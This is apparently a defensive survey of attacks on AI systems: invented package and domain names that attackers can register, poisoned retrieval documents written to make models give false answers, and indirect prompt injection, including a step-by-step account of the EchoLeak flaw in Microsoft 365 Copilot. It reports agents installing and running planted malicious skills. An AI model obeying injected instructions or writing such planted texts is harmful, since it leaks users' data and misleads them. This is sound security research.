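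Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw to install 14 skills, ten times each, and in 127 of 140 attempts it chose a name that nobody had registered. In 40 attempts to install one of the most downloaded skills, four different models never installed the right one, and they chose the same unregistered name 38 times.

The researchers picked the 14 skills because their names seemed likely to cause this problem, so the 91% rate doesn't apply to the whole marketplace. In a follow-up test, they traced the errors to ClawHub's installation guidance, which the assistant reads before every install. One word appears so often in that guidance that models seem to treat it as filler and drop it from the skill's name. A company's own documentation can therefore cause a fabrication even when it is accurate and nobody has tampered with it.

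When the user asked the assistant to use a planted skill, Claude models ran the hidden program in every attempt. GPT-5.4 Codex ran it in four of ten attempts because it inspected the skill's scripts first and sometimes refused.

These figures don't account for the malware scanners on GitHub and ClawHub, which might have stopped the attack. Spira and colleagues say that they published only harmless copies on the two sites and added the harmful parts on their own test machine. They cite other work in which simple changes got past such scanners, but they didn't test this themselves.

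### Whose problem it is

Spira and colleagues reported the attack to the companies involved, and most decided they were not responsible for fixing it. GitHub replied that it intends people to be able to create projects under available names, and that the risk comes from models and the tools built on them. Cursor said its reward programme excludes cases where someone asks the AI to follow untrusted instructions, including by downloading an untrusted repository. Anthropic pointed out that the assistants were other companies' products and that its programme excludes hallucinations. OpenAI and xAI also called the report out of scope, though xAI's safety team later accepted it for evaluation.

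Taken alone, each reply is reasonable. GitHub correctly registered an available name, and Anthropic does not control how Cursor downloads projects. But Cursor's reply does not quite fit the facts, because the user asked for a well-known project and the assistant chose the untrusted one. The company that builds the assistant is in the best position to act, since its code downloads the project.

A few companies were more open to changes. Google filed a bug with the product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings. ClawHub argued that its security reviews would block a malicious skill, but it was considering reserving risky names and making assistants check a skill's details before installing it.

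### Web addresses that nobody owns

Models also invent web addresses. Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting* (2026) describes what could happen if an attacker registers one and puts a fake login page there. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against this kind of attack, so its more dramatic conclusions warrant some caution.

The team asked two small, inexpensive models from 2025 a total of 685,339 questions about 913 well-known brands. It wrote the questions to provoke errors, for example by assuming that a particular service existed. The models produced 2.1 million different addresses, and 37% of them did not work. Ordinary users of stronger models would probably see a much lower rate.

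Most of the dead addresses were no use to an attacker. About half pointed to a missing page on a brand's real website, and another 39.5% added an invented prefix to a domain that someone already owned. Only 10.8%, or about 87,630 addresses, used a domain that nobody had registered. Unit 42's headline figure of 250,000 unregistered domains is hard to reconcile with this count, since 87,630 addresses cannot contain that many different domains, so the lower figure is safer to use.

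Unit 42 then watched for new registrations of the invented domains. On 8 March 2026, its models produced 13 addresses on a domain that resembled a national postal service's online marketplace. On 31 March, someone registered the domain and set up a fake version of the marketplace to steal card details. In another case, a domain the models had produced in February became a site for a malicious Android app 51 days later.

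These cases show that models and criminals can come up with the same name, but not that any model sent a victim to it. Criminals have long combined a brand with words like "login", and a watch list of tens of thousands of such names will match some of their choices by chance. One of Unit 42's own examples suggests coincidence, because a criminal had registered a fake domain for a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before the models produced it. The postal attacker used an AI coding assistant to build his site, but that doesn't show where he got the domain name.

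Still, the list was useful for defence. A new domain has no history of abuse, so reputation-based filters have no basis for blocking it. But a company that knows which addresses models tend to invent can register the most likely ones or watch for others registering them.

### Why checking that a name exists is not enough

Looking up each name before installing it does not protect against an attacker who has already registered the name, because the lookup will find the attacker's package. The check catches only names that nobody has registered, and those installations would have failed anyway.

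The check helps in one case, when a programmer saves a list of packages and installs them later. Rejecting an unregistered name keeps it off the list, so the programmer won't install a package that an attacker registers under that name in the meantime.

Raj and Sahu assessed the package's listing as well as checking that the package existed. Their 400-tree classifier did no better than a simple rule based on maintainers and a GitHub link. New packages from honest developers often fail such a rule, and Raj and Sahu did not test it against an attacker who makes a listing look genuine. The rule may be reasonable for choosing which packages a person should review, but it can't establish that a package is safe.

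Asking another model for help also had limited success. When Llama 3.1 could not produce a clean answer, Raj and Sahu passed the request to the larger Llama 3.3, which succeeded in only 14 of 85 cases. The two models often invented the same names. A model from another company might do better, but five models share 104 invented names, which suggests that this approach is limited too.

### Limiting the names a model can write

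Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, take a stricter approach and prevent the model from writing an unlisted name at all. Before each token, a model gives every possible next token a score, and a higher score makes that token more likely. PackMonitor detects when the model is writing an install command and changes the scores:

$$\tilde{\ell}(v) = \begin{cases} \ell(v) & \text{if token } v \text{ can still lead to a listed name} \\ -\infty & \text{if it cannot} \end{cases}$$

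Here $\ell(v)$ is the original score of token $v$. The model cannot choose a token whose score is minus infinity. If the list contains only numpy, pandas and pillow, a model that has written "p" can continue with "a" or "i", and once it has written "pa" it can only finish "pandas".

The list of real packages contained 706,618 names from PyPI. In tests on five open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues eliminated invented names from install commands, but the models took 7% to 28% longer to answer. Other remedies worked less well. DeepSeek-Coder invented 8.39% of the packages it recommended. That rate fell to 5.77% when the application put relevant package names in the context window and to 7.55% when the model checked its own answer. On another set of questions, further training cut DeepSeek-Coder's rate from 16.14% to 2.66% but made the model worse at following instructions.

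The zero is partly true by design, because the same list determines what the model can write and what counts as an invention. A name on the list can still be the wrong one. In the small example, a model about to invent a package beginning with "pa" would recommend pandas, whether or not pandas could do the job. PackMonitor also restricts only install commands, so the model can still invent a name in an import statement, which could lead the programmer to install it later.

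More importantly, an attacker's package is on the list as soon as PyPI includes it and the developer updates the list. An old list offers some accidental protection because it omits anything an attacker registered later, but it also omits new genuine packages. Training methods that use the registry to label names as real or invented have the same problem. Churilov notes that if an attacker registers an invented name first, the method would label it as real. This should be rare for now, at about 1% in six months.

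### Approved lists, lookups and isolated installs

A list of reviewed packages does not have this weakness, because registering an invented name does not add it to the list. Developers who run their own model could give PackMonitor such a list, but a simpler check works with any model. When the agent calls a tool to install a package, the application's code looks for the name on the list and refuses the call if it isn't there.

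Somebody has to maintain the list of approved packages. An agent that builds unusual software will often request new ones, and an employee has to review each request. The employee should check the package on the project's official site and not rely on the model's explanation, since a model that invented the name can also invent a plausible reason for it.

An approved list is less practical for GitHub projects, because people often want to try one that appeared last week. For these projects, Spira and colleagues recommend that the application refuse to download anything until a search has taken place. The rule belongs in the code that performs the download, because whether a model searches without being forced to may depend on how the user phrases the request.

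A search result still needs checking. Cursor CLI fetched the wrong project in 62 of the 939 downloads that followed a search. ClawHub's search ranks skills partly by descriptions that their publishers write, so a planted skill could rank above the real one. The application is safer if it takes the full address from a source that an attacker cannot edit, such as the project's official website or a link from the user. Asking the user to confirm the owner helps less, because a user who left the owner out of the request probably didn't know it.

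Registries and marketplaces could protect people whose applications make none of these checks by reserving the names that models invent most often, or by redirecting those names to the genuine project. Spira and colleagues also suggest that GitHub could forbid two owners from using the same project name. That seems too drastic, since programmers routinely keep their own copies of other people's projects under the original name.

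A developer can often avoid the problem with web addresses by listing the addresses of the services the application needs in its settings and blocking all others. A research agent that has to browse widely can't be limited to such a list, but the developer can at least restrict it to addresses that come from a search result or the user, and prevent it from entering passwords on unapproved sites.

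Some bad installs will get past every check, so it matters what the installed program can reach. NanoClaw, a relative of OpenClaw, runs each agent in a container, a closed-off environment within the computer. Its developers told Spira and colleagues that the test attack had stayed inside the container, but that anyone who gains access to an agent can steal all the data the agent can see. A container therefore does little to protect a company's passwords if they are stored inside it.

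The environment for trying out new packages should contain no real passwords or customer data, and something outside the agent's control should limit its internet connections. ZeroClaw, another relative, blocked one common command for sending data out, but in the test the data left through the web browser instead. Isolation also protects only the environment where the agent runs the package. If a developer later adds the same package to the shop's payment system, the attacker's code can access real customers' details there, so someone still has to check where the package came from before it is used outside the test environment.

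## False documents planted where a model retrieves its facts

An attacker who can edit a page that an application searches can write a false answer there. This is more direct than registering an invented package name, which works only if a model later produces that name. The edited page needs only a false claim, such as a longer refund period or a company's bankruptcy, and doesn't have to contain an instruction.

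### What a planted text has to do

A RAG application uses a program called a retriever to find texts that match a question. The retriever converts the question and every stored text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when the texts are on similar subjects. The application then puts the few texts closest to the question, often five, into the context window.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out what a planted text must achieve in this design. The attacker chooses a question $Q$ and a false answer $R$, then adds a text $P$ to the collection $\mathcal{D}$. Two conditions have to hold:

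$$P \in \mathcal{E}(Q;\,\mathcal{D}\cup\{P\}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{LLM}(Q,\{P\}) = R$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of texts that the retriever selects. The first condition, retrieval, requires the planted text to be among them. The second, generation, requires the model to give the false answer when it reads the planted text alone. Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. A text that merely repeats the question would match it very well but contain no answer, while a convincing false account might match the question too poorly for the retriever to select it.

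Zou and colleagues tested the attack by adding five texts for each target question to a collection of 2,681,468 texts. The model gave the false answer to 97% of the target questions, even though the attacker could not read the collection or query the retriever or the model. The size of the collection gives little protection because a retriever selects the few texts closest to the question.

The 97% figure is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from models of early 2024 and before, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. Five planted texts can also fill a context window that holds five passages, so the model may never have received a page that contradicted them. The result is good evidence that planted texts reach the model, but weaker evidence that the model follows a false page over a true one.

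Zou and colleagues mention websites, Wikipedia and a company's private documents, which an insider could edit, as places where an attacker could plant false text. They cite an earlier estimate that attackers could have tampered with 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles.

### One false text among true ones

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) pointed out that most earlier attacks relied on an attacker being able to plant enough texts to outnumber the true ones. The paper's attack, CorruptRAG, needs only one planted text, which presents the correct answer as out of date.

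*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) also planted a single text of at most 100 words. Earlier attackers usually left out the correct answer, since mentioning it might prompt the model to recall it. The DenialRAG text names the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it. The researchers took 100 questions from each of three public question sets, kept only those the system had answered correctly before the attack, and gave the model five retrieved passages. The table shows how often the false answer appeared in the reply, averaged over the three sets.

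| Attack | What the planted text does | Four cheaper models | Four stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, with one text | Asserts the false answer | 55% | 43% |
| AuthChain | Cites invented experts or institutions | 74% | 49% |
| CorruptRAG | Calls the correct answer outdated | 77% | 65% |
| DenialRAG | Names the correct answer and rejects it | 84% | 53% |

The cheaper models included Mistral-7B and GPT-5-mini, and the stronger ones included GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. When Zhurekbay and colleagues removed the denial and left only the false claim, the attack's success rate fell by about 17 percentage points. The denial helps most against weaker models. On GPT-5.5, DenialRAG succeeded only 40% of the time, while CorruptRAG's false updates succeeded 79% of the time. This is plausibly because a strong model can compare a flat denial with what it learned in training but cannot check a claim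 that something has changed since then.

DenialRAG's average success rate rose from 52% on GPT-4o to 69% on the newer GPT-5.2, then fell to 40% on GPT-5.5. A text written more like an instruction misled GPT-5.2 even more often, on 91% to 99% of questions.

These rates are probably somewhat too high, because any reply containing the false answer counted as a successful attack, even if it mentioned that answer only to warn the user that a page had given the wrong figure.

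Adding true passages alongside the planted one gave little or no protection to the two small models that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested for this. With Llama-3.1-8B, the DenialRAG attack succeeded on 86% of questions when the planted text was the only passage and on 83% when there were nineteen others. With Mistral-7B, the rate rose from 87% to 93%.

### False updates

Some applications add a step, called conflict resolution, that compares the retrieved passages with each other or with the model's own knowledge before the model answers. In *PURPOSE*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed an attack against these applications. Most planted texts contradict well-known facts, which conflict resolution is meant to detect. A PURPOSE text is consistent with those facts but adds an invented recent event that changes the answer.

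In the kettle shop, a crude false page would say that the refund period had always been ninety days. A false update would correctly give the old period as thirty days but say that the shop extended it last month. The model can't check this against its training data, because the supposed change happened after training. It also can't reject all such claims, since developers use retrieval largely to give models information that has changed.

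Wang and colleagues tested five models on three question sets, with one planted text per question. Without a conflict resolver, the reply supported only the false answer in 42% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and question set. When they used one of three resolvers and compared four attacks, PURPOSE had the highest success rate in 35 of 45 settings.

The improvement came from the generation condition. The retriever selected a PURPOSE text for 73% to 100% of questions, compared with 98% to 100% for PoisonedRAG, so PURPOSE texts reached the model less often but were more effective when they did. Blocking crude planted texts at the search stage therefore might not remove the more convincing ones.

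On GPT-5.2, an older attack that flatly contradicts the known facts worked better than false updates in five of the nine settings with a resolver. The DeepSeek model that wrote the planted texts also judged the replies, which could have biased the results, but its labels matched the researchers' own in 293 of 300 cases.

### When models follow the page and when they follow memory

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds of knowledge conflict. The first is between the context window and the model's memory, meaning what it learned in training. The second is between passages in the context window, such as two help pages with different refund periods. The third is within the model's memory, and appears when the model answers differently after someone rephrases the question. A planted text can contradict the model's memory, the other passages, or both.

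Researchers have found that models can trust the text they are given too little or too much. According to *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), a 2021 study found that models often kept to a memorised fact when the context contradicted it. Later studies found that large models followed coherent outside evidence even when it contradicted their memorised knowledge, and did so more when that knowledge was weak.

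In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B passages altered to contain a wrong answer. On easy questions, the model gave the passage's answer 46% of the time and its remembered answer 43% of the time. On hard questions, the figures were 64% and 12%. As the researchers strengthened the evidence for the wrong answer over four levels, the model's use of it rose from 49% to 74%.

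When a model has little information about a subject, such as a small company's returns policy, relying on a retrieved page is usually sensible because the page is likely to contain more. But this reliance also gives an attacker's false page the best chance of succeeding on such subjects.

When two pages disagree about something the model has never encountered, memory can't help, and the apparent source of each claim may decide the answer. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated this effect by inventing people, buildings and companies. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables that differed in one fact, such as a person's date of birth, first without sources and then with an invented source for each table. They measured how much the sources changed the probability of choosing table A:

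$$SP = P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources})$$

If a model's probability of choosing table A rose from 50% before it saw the sources to 65% afterwards, its source preference would be 0.15. On average over 7,440 pairs, all 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one without. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either private individuals or social media users. All 13 tended to prefer newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

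These preferences are reasonable but fragile. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse them, even though repetition adds no support, so an attacker could make up for a weak source with several copies. The source labels in the experiment were also just text next to the tables. In a real collection, an attacker who writes a false page can usually attribute it to a respectable source.

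Schuster and colleagues gave models two unsourced tables that offered no basis for choosing an answer, and let them say that the question could not be answered. Most models chose an answer anyway. The average probability of calling the question unanswerable was 0.2% for OLMo-2 7B and 59.4% for Qwen2.5 32B, so developers should test the particular model they use.

### Why a fixed rule fails

It might seem safest to choose one source in advance and always follow it. A short calculation shows why this goes wrong. Suppose that memory is right with probability $m$ and the page with probability $c$, that their errors are independent, and that exactly one of them is right when they disagree. Then

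$$P(\text{memory is right} \mid \text{they disagree}) = \frac{m(1-c)}{m(1-c)+c(1-m)}$$

Suppose that, for a well-known subject, a model's memory is right 90% of the time and the retrieved page 70%. Memory is right and the page wrong in 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Memory is therefore right in 0.27/0.34, or 79%, of the disagreements.

| Question | Memory right | Page right | Memory right when they disagree |
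|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known subject | 90% | 70% | 0.27/0.34 = 79% |
| Obscure subject | 30% | 70% | 0.09/0.58 = 16% |
| Obscure subject, after an attack | 30% | 10% | 0.27/0.34 = 79% |

An application that always trusts the retrieved page gets most disagreements wrong in the first and third rows, and one that always trusts the model's memory gets most of them wrong in the second. A more careful developer might use memory for famous facts and the page for obscure ones, which works unless somebody plants a false page about an obscure fact.

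The attack barely changes the overall figures. If an application handles 1,000 different questions equally often and its pages are right 70% of the time, an attack that reduces one question's reliability to 10% lowers the average from 70% to 69.94%. Nobody would notice that drop in a monthly report, even though people who asked that question would probably get the wrong answer.

The calculation leaves out cases where both sources are wrong. It also assumes the two sources are independent, which isn't true when the model learned the same false claim in training. The model's memory and the page then agree, so there is no conflict to detect.

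Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, make the argument more general and test it. They score a right answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0, and let $\pi$ be the share of pages that are right. A rule that ignores $\pi$ then has an average score of

$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

where $S(1)$ is its score on right pages and $S(0)$ its score on wrong ones. On a graph, this is a straight line. Take a rule that scores 70 points out of 100 on right pages and −65 on wrong ones. It would average 56.5 if 90% of the pages were right, but only 2.5 if half of them were. Someone who knows $\pi$ can switch to whichever rule does best at that value, and so will never do worse than a fixed rule.

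The GRACE benchmark keeps each question fixed and changes only what the model retrieves, which is a set of linked facts from Wikidata. One version contains the correct facts, another lacks a fact needed for the answer, a third has a wrong answer in place of the right one, and a fourth contains both answers. Any difference in a model's score between versions must come from the retrieved facts. An ordinary benchmark with different questions for each condition could not separate the effect of bad retrieved facts from that of a hard question.

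Pham and Tran tested 13 existing methods. With Qwen3.5-35B, the methods that followed the context or left the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 points on correct facts and −57 to −74 on wrong ones. Two methods that relied more on memory avoided the large losses but scored only 40 and 1 on correct facts, and no method did well on both.

A more sophisticated method, AdaCAD, measures how much the retrieved text changes the model's predictions and gives the text more weight when the change is large. But a large change doesn't show whether the text or the model's original prediction is correct. When Llama-3.1-8B had learned the correct answer but the retrieved facts were wrong, it answered wrongly 70% of the time with AdaCAD. With an ordinary prompt, it answered wrongly 20% of the time, mainly because it declined to answer more often.

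Pham and Tran's own system asks the model what it knows in six separate runs, which shows how consistently it makes each claim. It then compares these claims with the retrieved facts and estimates how likely each possible answer is to be right. A developer sets $\pi$, and the system adjusts the estimate for any answer that came from the page:

$$\operatorname{logit} P' = \operatorname{logit} P + \operatorname{logit}\pi - \operatorname{logit}\pi_0$$

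The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. In the system's training data, the share of correct pages, $\pi_0$, is 25%. Suppose the system gives a page's answer a 50% chance of being correct. If the developer expects 75% of pages to be correct, that chance rises to 90%. The system answers only if its best candidate is more than 50% likely to be correct.

On GRACE, the system scored 45.3 points with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. With Llama, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5. Pham and Tran used GRACE for development, so other tests are a better guide. On questions about housing law, where the model knew little, the system scored 2.0 with Qwen, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt.

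The system also needs a good value for $\pi$, which is hard to set when a page may have been planted. An honest developer would base $\pi$ on the collection's usual reliability, but an attack on one question barely changes that reliability. The wrong facts in GRACE are also simple substitutions rather than false updates written to look credible, so the benchmark doesn't test how the system would handle PURPOSE.

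### Search answers that repeated jokes

A false page on the open web can mislead a model even when nobody intended it to. Pham and Tran recall that in May 2024 Google's AI search summaries advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Both summaries accurately reflected their sources, which were a joke in a forum thread for the glue and a satirical article for the rocks.

Pham and Tran say the model had already learned the correct information. This is plausible, but they did not test that model. Either way, both pages met Zou's two conditions by accident. Few serious writers discuss how many rocks to eat, so a satirical article on the subject probably had little competition in the search results. Someone trying to mislead a search assistant could exploit similar gaps, for example by publishing a page about a small business or a little-known person.

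A search company can't treat every disagreement between pages as a sign of an attack. Pham and Tran cite a 2026 study in which 57% of web queries retrieved paragraphs that contradicted each other. Most of the contradictions presumably came from paragraphs that were outdated, mistaken or about slightly different things.

### Answering from each document separately

When a model answers from all the retrieved passages together, one planted text can change the answer. RobustRAG limits this risk by dividing the passages into groups, getting an answer from each group, and taking a vote, so a single planted text can change only one group's answer.

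Zhurekbay and colleagues compared this with four other defences. The table gives DenialRAG's success rates, averaged over their three question sets.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 74% | 69% |
| Rewording the question before the search | 81% | 61% | 60% |
| Telling the model to be sceptical (InstructRAG) | 87% | 20% | 22% |
| Filtering out suspicious passages (TrustRAG) | 56% | 41% | 41% |
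| Comparing passages with memory (AstuteRAG) | 79% | 64% | 8% |
| Separate answers and a vote (RobustRAG) | 24% | 14% | 20% |

Voting was the only defence that worked fairly well on all three models. AstuteRAG did better on GPT-5.2 but barely helped Mistral-7B, probably because a model with less stored knowledge has less to compare a page with. Under RobustRAG, all five attacks tested succeeded at similar rates, from 34% to 39%, on one question set with Mistral-7B, so some of these successes may come from the set's questions or the scoring method rather than the planted text's wording.

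Zhurekbay and colleagues do not report how often these defences reject a correct answer. Voting can reject one that appears on only one page. If the shop changed its refund period yesterday and has updated only one of the five help pages that the application retrieves, the other four outvote it and the customer gets the old policy. An attacker can also win the vote by planting several texts.

Wang and colleagues did measure accuracy without an attack, so their results give a better idea of how much the defenses reduce it. The table averages their figures for five models and three question sets. FaithfulRAG checks individual facts in the passages against the model's memory, and MADAM-RAG has several model agents debate the retrieved documents. A response that treated the correct and false answers as equally plausible counts as accurate in the first two columns and does not count as a false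 answer in the last.

| Method | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under PURPOSE | Only the false answer under PURPOSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict resolver | 77% | 22% | 74% |
| AstuteRAG | 89% | 61% | 36% |
| FaithfulRAG | 74% | 19% | 78% |
| MADAM-RAG | 59% | 54% | 18% |

MADAM-RAG gave the fewest false answers, but it was much less accurate when nobody had attacked it. With GPT-5.2 on one question set, accuracy without an attack fell from 77% to 36%. Much of its resistance with that model came from not giving a usable answer. Under attack on the same questions, more than half its replies supported neither the correct answer nor the false one.

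AstuteRAG improved accuracy even without an attack, probably because the questions came from public datasets full of facts that large models had learned in training. But in GRACE, AstuteRAG with Qwen scored 40 points on correct facts, well below the methods that followed the context. A shop's AI assistant would probably be closer to the GRACE case, because its model would not have been trained on a refund policy written yesterday.

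The protection also varied a great deal by model. With AstuteRAG in place, PURPOSE still produced only the false answer in 67% to 77% of cases on Llama-3.3-70B, but in 6% to 21% on GPT-5.2. A developer who switches to a cheaper model may lose most of the protection even if the rest of the application stays the same.

Results can also depend on who runs the test. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a system called TCR to give the model signals about how well the passage matches the question, whether its facts are consistent, and whether the model could answer without it. They report that TCR reduced how often misleading text overrode the model's knowledge by 29.3 percentage points compared with ordinary prompting. When Pham and Tran ran TCR on GRACE with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 17.0 points, while an ordinary prompt scored 27.5. The two tests use different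 questions and kinds of retrieved text, so TCR may just not transfer well. Even so, a developer should not rely on a defence that only its designers have tested.

### Giving some sources more weight

An application can also give some sources more weight than others. The models in Schuster's experiment already did this to some extent, but they relied on labels in the text, and repeated claims could override their preferences. Schuster and colleagues trained models to ignore repeated claims, which reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.

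The application is safer if it records where each text came from when the text enters the collection, and keeps that record where the text's writer cannot change it. The shop could mark its official policy page as the only source for refund periods and exclude reviews and forum posts from those answers. It should also count several copies of the same claim as one source. An attacker could not then change the answers by putting an official-looking heading in a review, and would need access to the policy page itself.

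Weighting sources by trust can mislead a model when the less trusted source is right. Customers may report a dangerous fault in a kettle on a forum weeks before the manufacturer admits it, and an assistant that ignores forums would keep telling people that the kettle is safe. Source weighting therefore works better for questions on which one party has the final say, such as the shop's refund policy, than for facts that outsiders may discover first.

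### Showing the conflict to the user

When an application can't tell which page is right, it can report the disagreement and where each claim comes from. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four open models to do something similar. Each model first judges whether each document supports an answer, then decides what kind of disagreement there is, such as outdated information or a difference of opinion, and finally answers with citations or refuses.

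They tested the models on 736 questions, 128 of which the documents could not answer. They measured refusals with an F1 score, which is high only if a model refuses most of the questions it should and few of the others. The untrained models scored at most 0.429 and the trained ones at least 0.826. Shortening the instructions from 1,965 words to 40 made little difference to the trained models. This is encouraging, given how easily small changes in a prompt affected abstention in Moon's experiment.

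The test contained only 37 questions with misinformation, and it did not cover conflicts between the documents and the model's memory. The results show that a model can learn to recognise inadequate evidence, but they do not show that the same model would recognise a convincing false update.

An attacker can also exploit an assistant that reports every conflict between its sources. A planted page that can't make the assistant give a false refund period might still make it present the true one as disputed, or stop it from answering. Some users will then believe the false page, especially if it looks more recent. Reporting the conflict is better than giving a confident wrong answer when the user can easily check, for example by opening the shop's policy page. It is much less useful to a patient who can't judge between two medical sources.

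If a refund agent's sources disagree about the refund period, the code that checks refunds can take the period from a setting that only the shop's managers can change. For information that isn't stored in such a setting, Wang and colleagues recommend checking whether a claimed update is traceable, verifiable and valid for the date in question. An application could hold the payment until it finds the change on the responsible organisation's own website. If the organisation is slow to update its site, customers with a genuine claim will have to wait, or an employee will have to confirm the change by phone.

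## Instructions hidden in retrieved email and documents

A planted page with a false refund period works only if the model accepts the claim, but an attacker can also plant a request and only needs the model to carry it out. This is called indirect prompt injection. One of the best-documented cases is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, such as Outlook, Word and Teams.

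### How one email could have taken company data

Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that Copilot is a RAG application. It searches an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats for text that bears on each question. Only people inside the company can use Copilot, but anyone can send them an email. The attack had four steps:

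1. An outsider sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot. As Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains, Microsoft's search system indexes the text of emails, which makes it available to Copilot.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question. The search selects the email as relevant, and the application puts it into the context window beside the company's own documents.
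3. The model treats the email's text as a request and writes private information from the context window into its reply.
4. The employee's software displays the reply. In doing so it automatically contacts an outside server, and the private information goes with that request.

Microsoft's existing filters did not stop the researchers' email.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to click on anything, though the employee does have to use Copilot. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) says that Copilot scans emails in the background, but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, says that Copilot retrieves the email when the employee asks a question. Ravia's account agrees with *EchoLeak*.

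The attack could have taken anything in the context window, including the chat history and any documents that Copilot had fetched. The context window held only part of what the employee could open, but asking about a confidential project would have brought the confidential documents into it.

Microsoft tried a fix in April 2025, found further problems in May and finished the repair that month. It made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was a very long time for such a repair. He said it took that long partly because Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

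Nobody has reported a real attack. Microsoft said that its customers were unaffected. CISA, the American cyber-security agency, listed exploitation as "none" in an assessment included in the public vulnerability record kept by GCVE (2025). An employee would have seen little sign of a theft, so Microsoft's claim depends mainly on what the company could find in its own records.

The same record lists two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores differ mostly because only Microsoft counted the damage as spreading beyond the flawed component. Microsoft's rating seems closer to the researchers' account, in which a fault in a chat assistant exposed mail, files and chats.

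### Why an outsider could borrow an employee's access

Microsoft repaired the route that Aim had reported. Gruss argued that the underlying fault lies in how developers build agents, which handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". His argument depends on three premises:

1. Instructions and data reach the model through one channel. Copilot's context window contained the employee's question, the company's documents and the outsider's email as a single sequence of tokens.
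2. The model infers how much authority a passage has from its wording and position. In the role-tag experiments, models relied mainly on how a passage sounded, and the sender of an email chooses how it sounds.
3. The application acts with the user's permissions. Copilot could read what the employee could read, and Microsoft (2025) warns that injected text can also lead to unintended actions "using the user's credentials".

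An outsider who gets text into the context window can therefore sometimes use the employee's permissions without having an account. Ravia compares this to an ordinary Unix program that gets access to protected files by calling another program with higher permissions, an older form of the confused-deputy problem. He calls the new form an "LLM scope violation", because an email from outside the company should not give its sender access to data from inside it.

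The first premise is true of current models. The second is a matter of degree, since a better-trained model may be right about authority far more often, so the conclusion includes the word "sometimes". The developer decides whether the third is true. For example, a program that can only sort public product reviews also mixes instructions with data, but it has hardly any permissions for an outsider to use.

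### The comparison with SQL injection

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C sets out the UK National Cyber Security Centre's case that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. His example is a recruiter's program that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model follows it as an instruction instead of treating it as part of the CV.

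David C argues that language models lack the separation between instructions and data that protects databases. He sees training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking which text is data, as an attempt to add it. These measures make attacks harder but leave some risk. He has less faith in filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

Microsoft's record for EchoLeak fits his complaint about the comparison. The record lists the flaw under a standard category for programs that fail to neutralise "special elements" in their output. A developer can list the special elements in a database command, such as quotation marks, but can't do the same for an English sentence, because any ordinary word can be part of a request.

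David C says that attacks on databases peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into a large share of websites without protecting them, and that it took a decade of breaches to change developers' habits. He expects a similar wave if developers now add language models to most applications in the same way. He suggests that language models may be a poor choice for applications that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

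An incomplete defence can still be worth having, as locks and spam filters are. Its value depends on how low training can push the rate of successful attacks and on how many chances an attacker gets.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers teach a model the ranking that role tags are meant to establish by training it on examples in which a document contains an instruction that the user did not give. The model receives a reward when it ignores that instruction and still completes the user's task. The second condition is necessary because a model that ignored documents altogether would be safe from hidden instructions but useless for tasks that depend on documents.

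OpenAI generates many of these examples with an attacking model called GPT-Red. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how the model tries an injection, observes the response and adjusts its next attempt. OpenAI trained it alongside a set of defending models, so each side improved against the other. On a copy of a public indirect-injection test, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, while human attackers succeeded in only a small share. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks to train its released models since GPT-5.3.

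The best current comparison comes from Anthropic's July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5, which uses an indirect-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results.

| Model | Attack succeeds on one attempt | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
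| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
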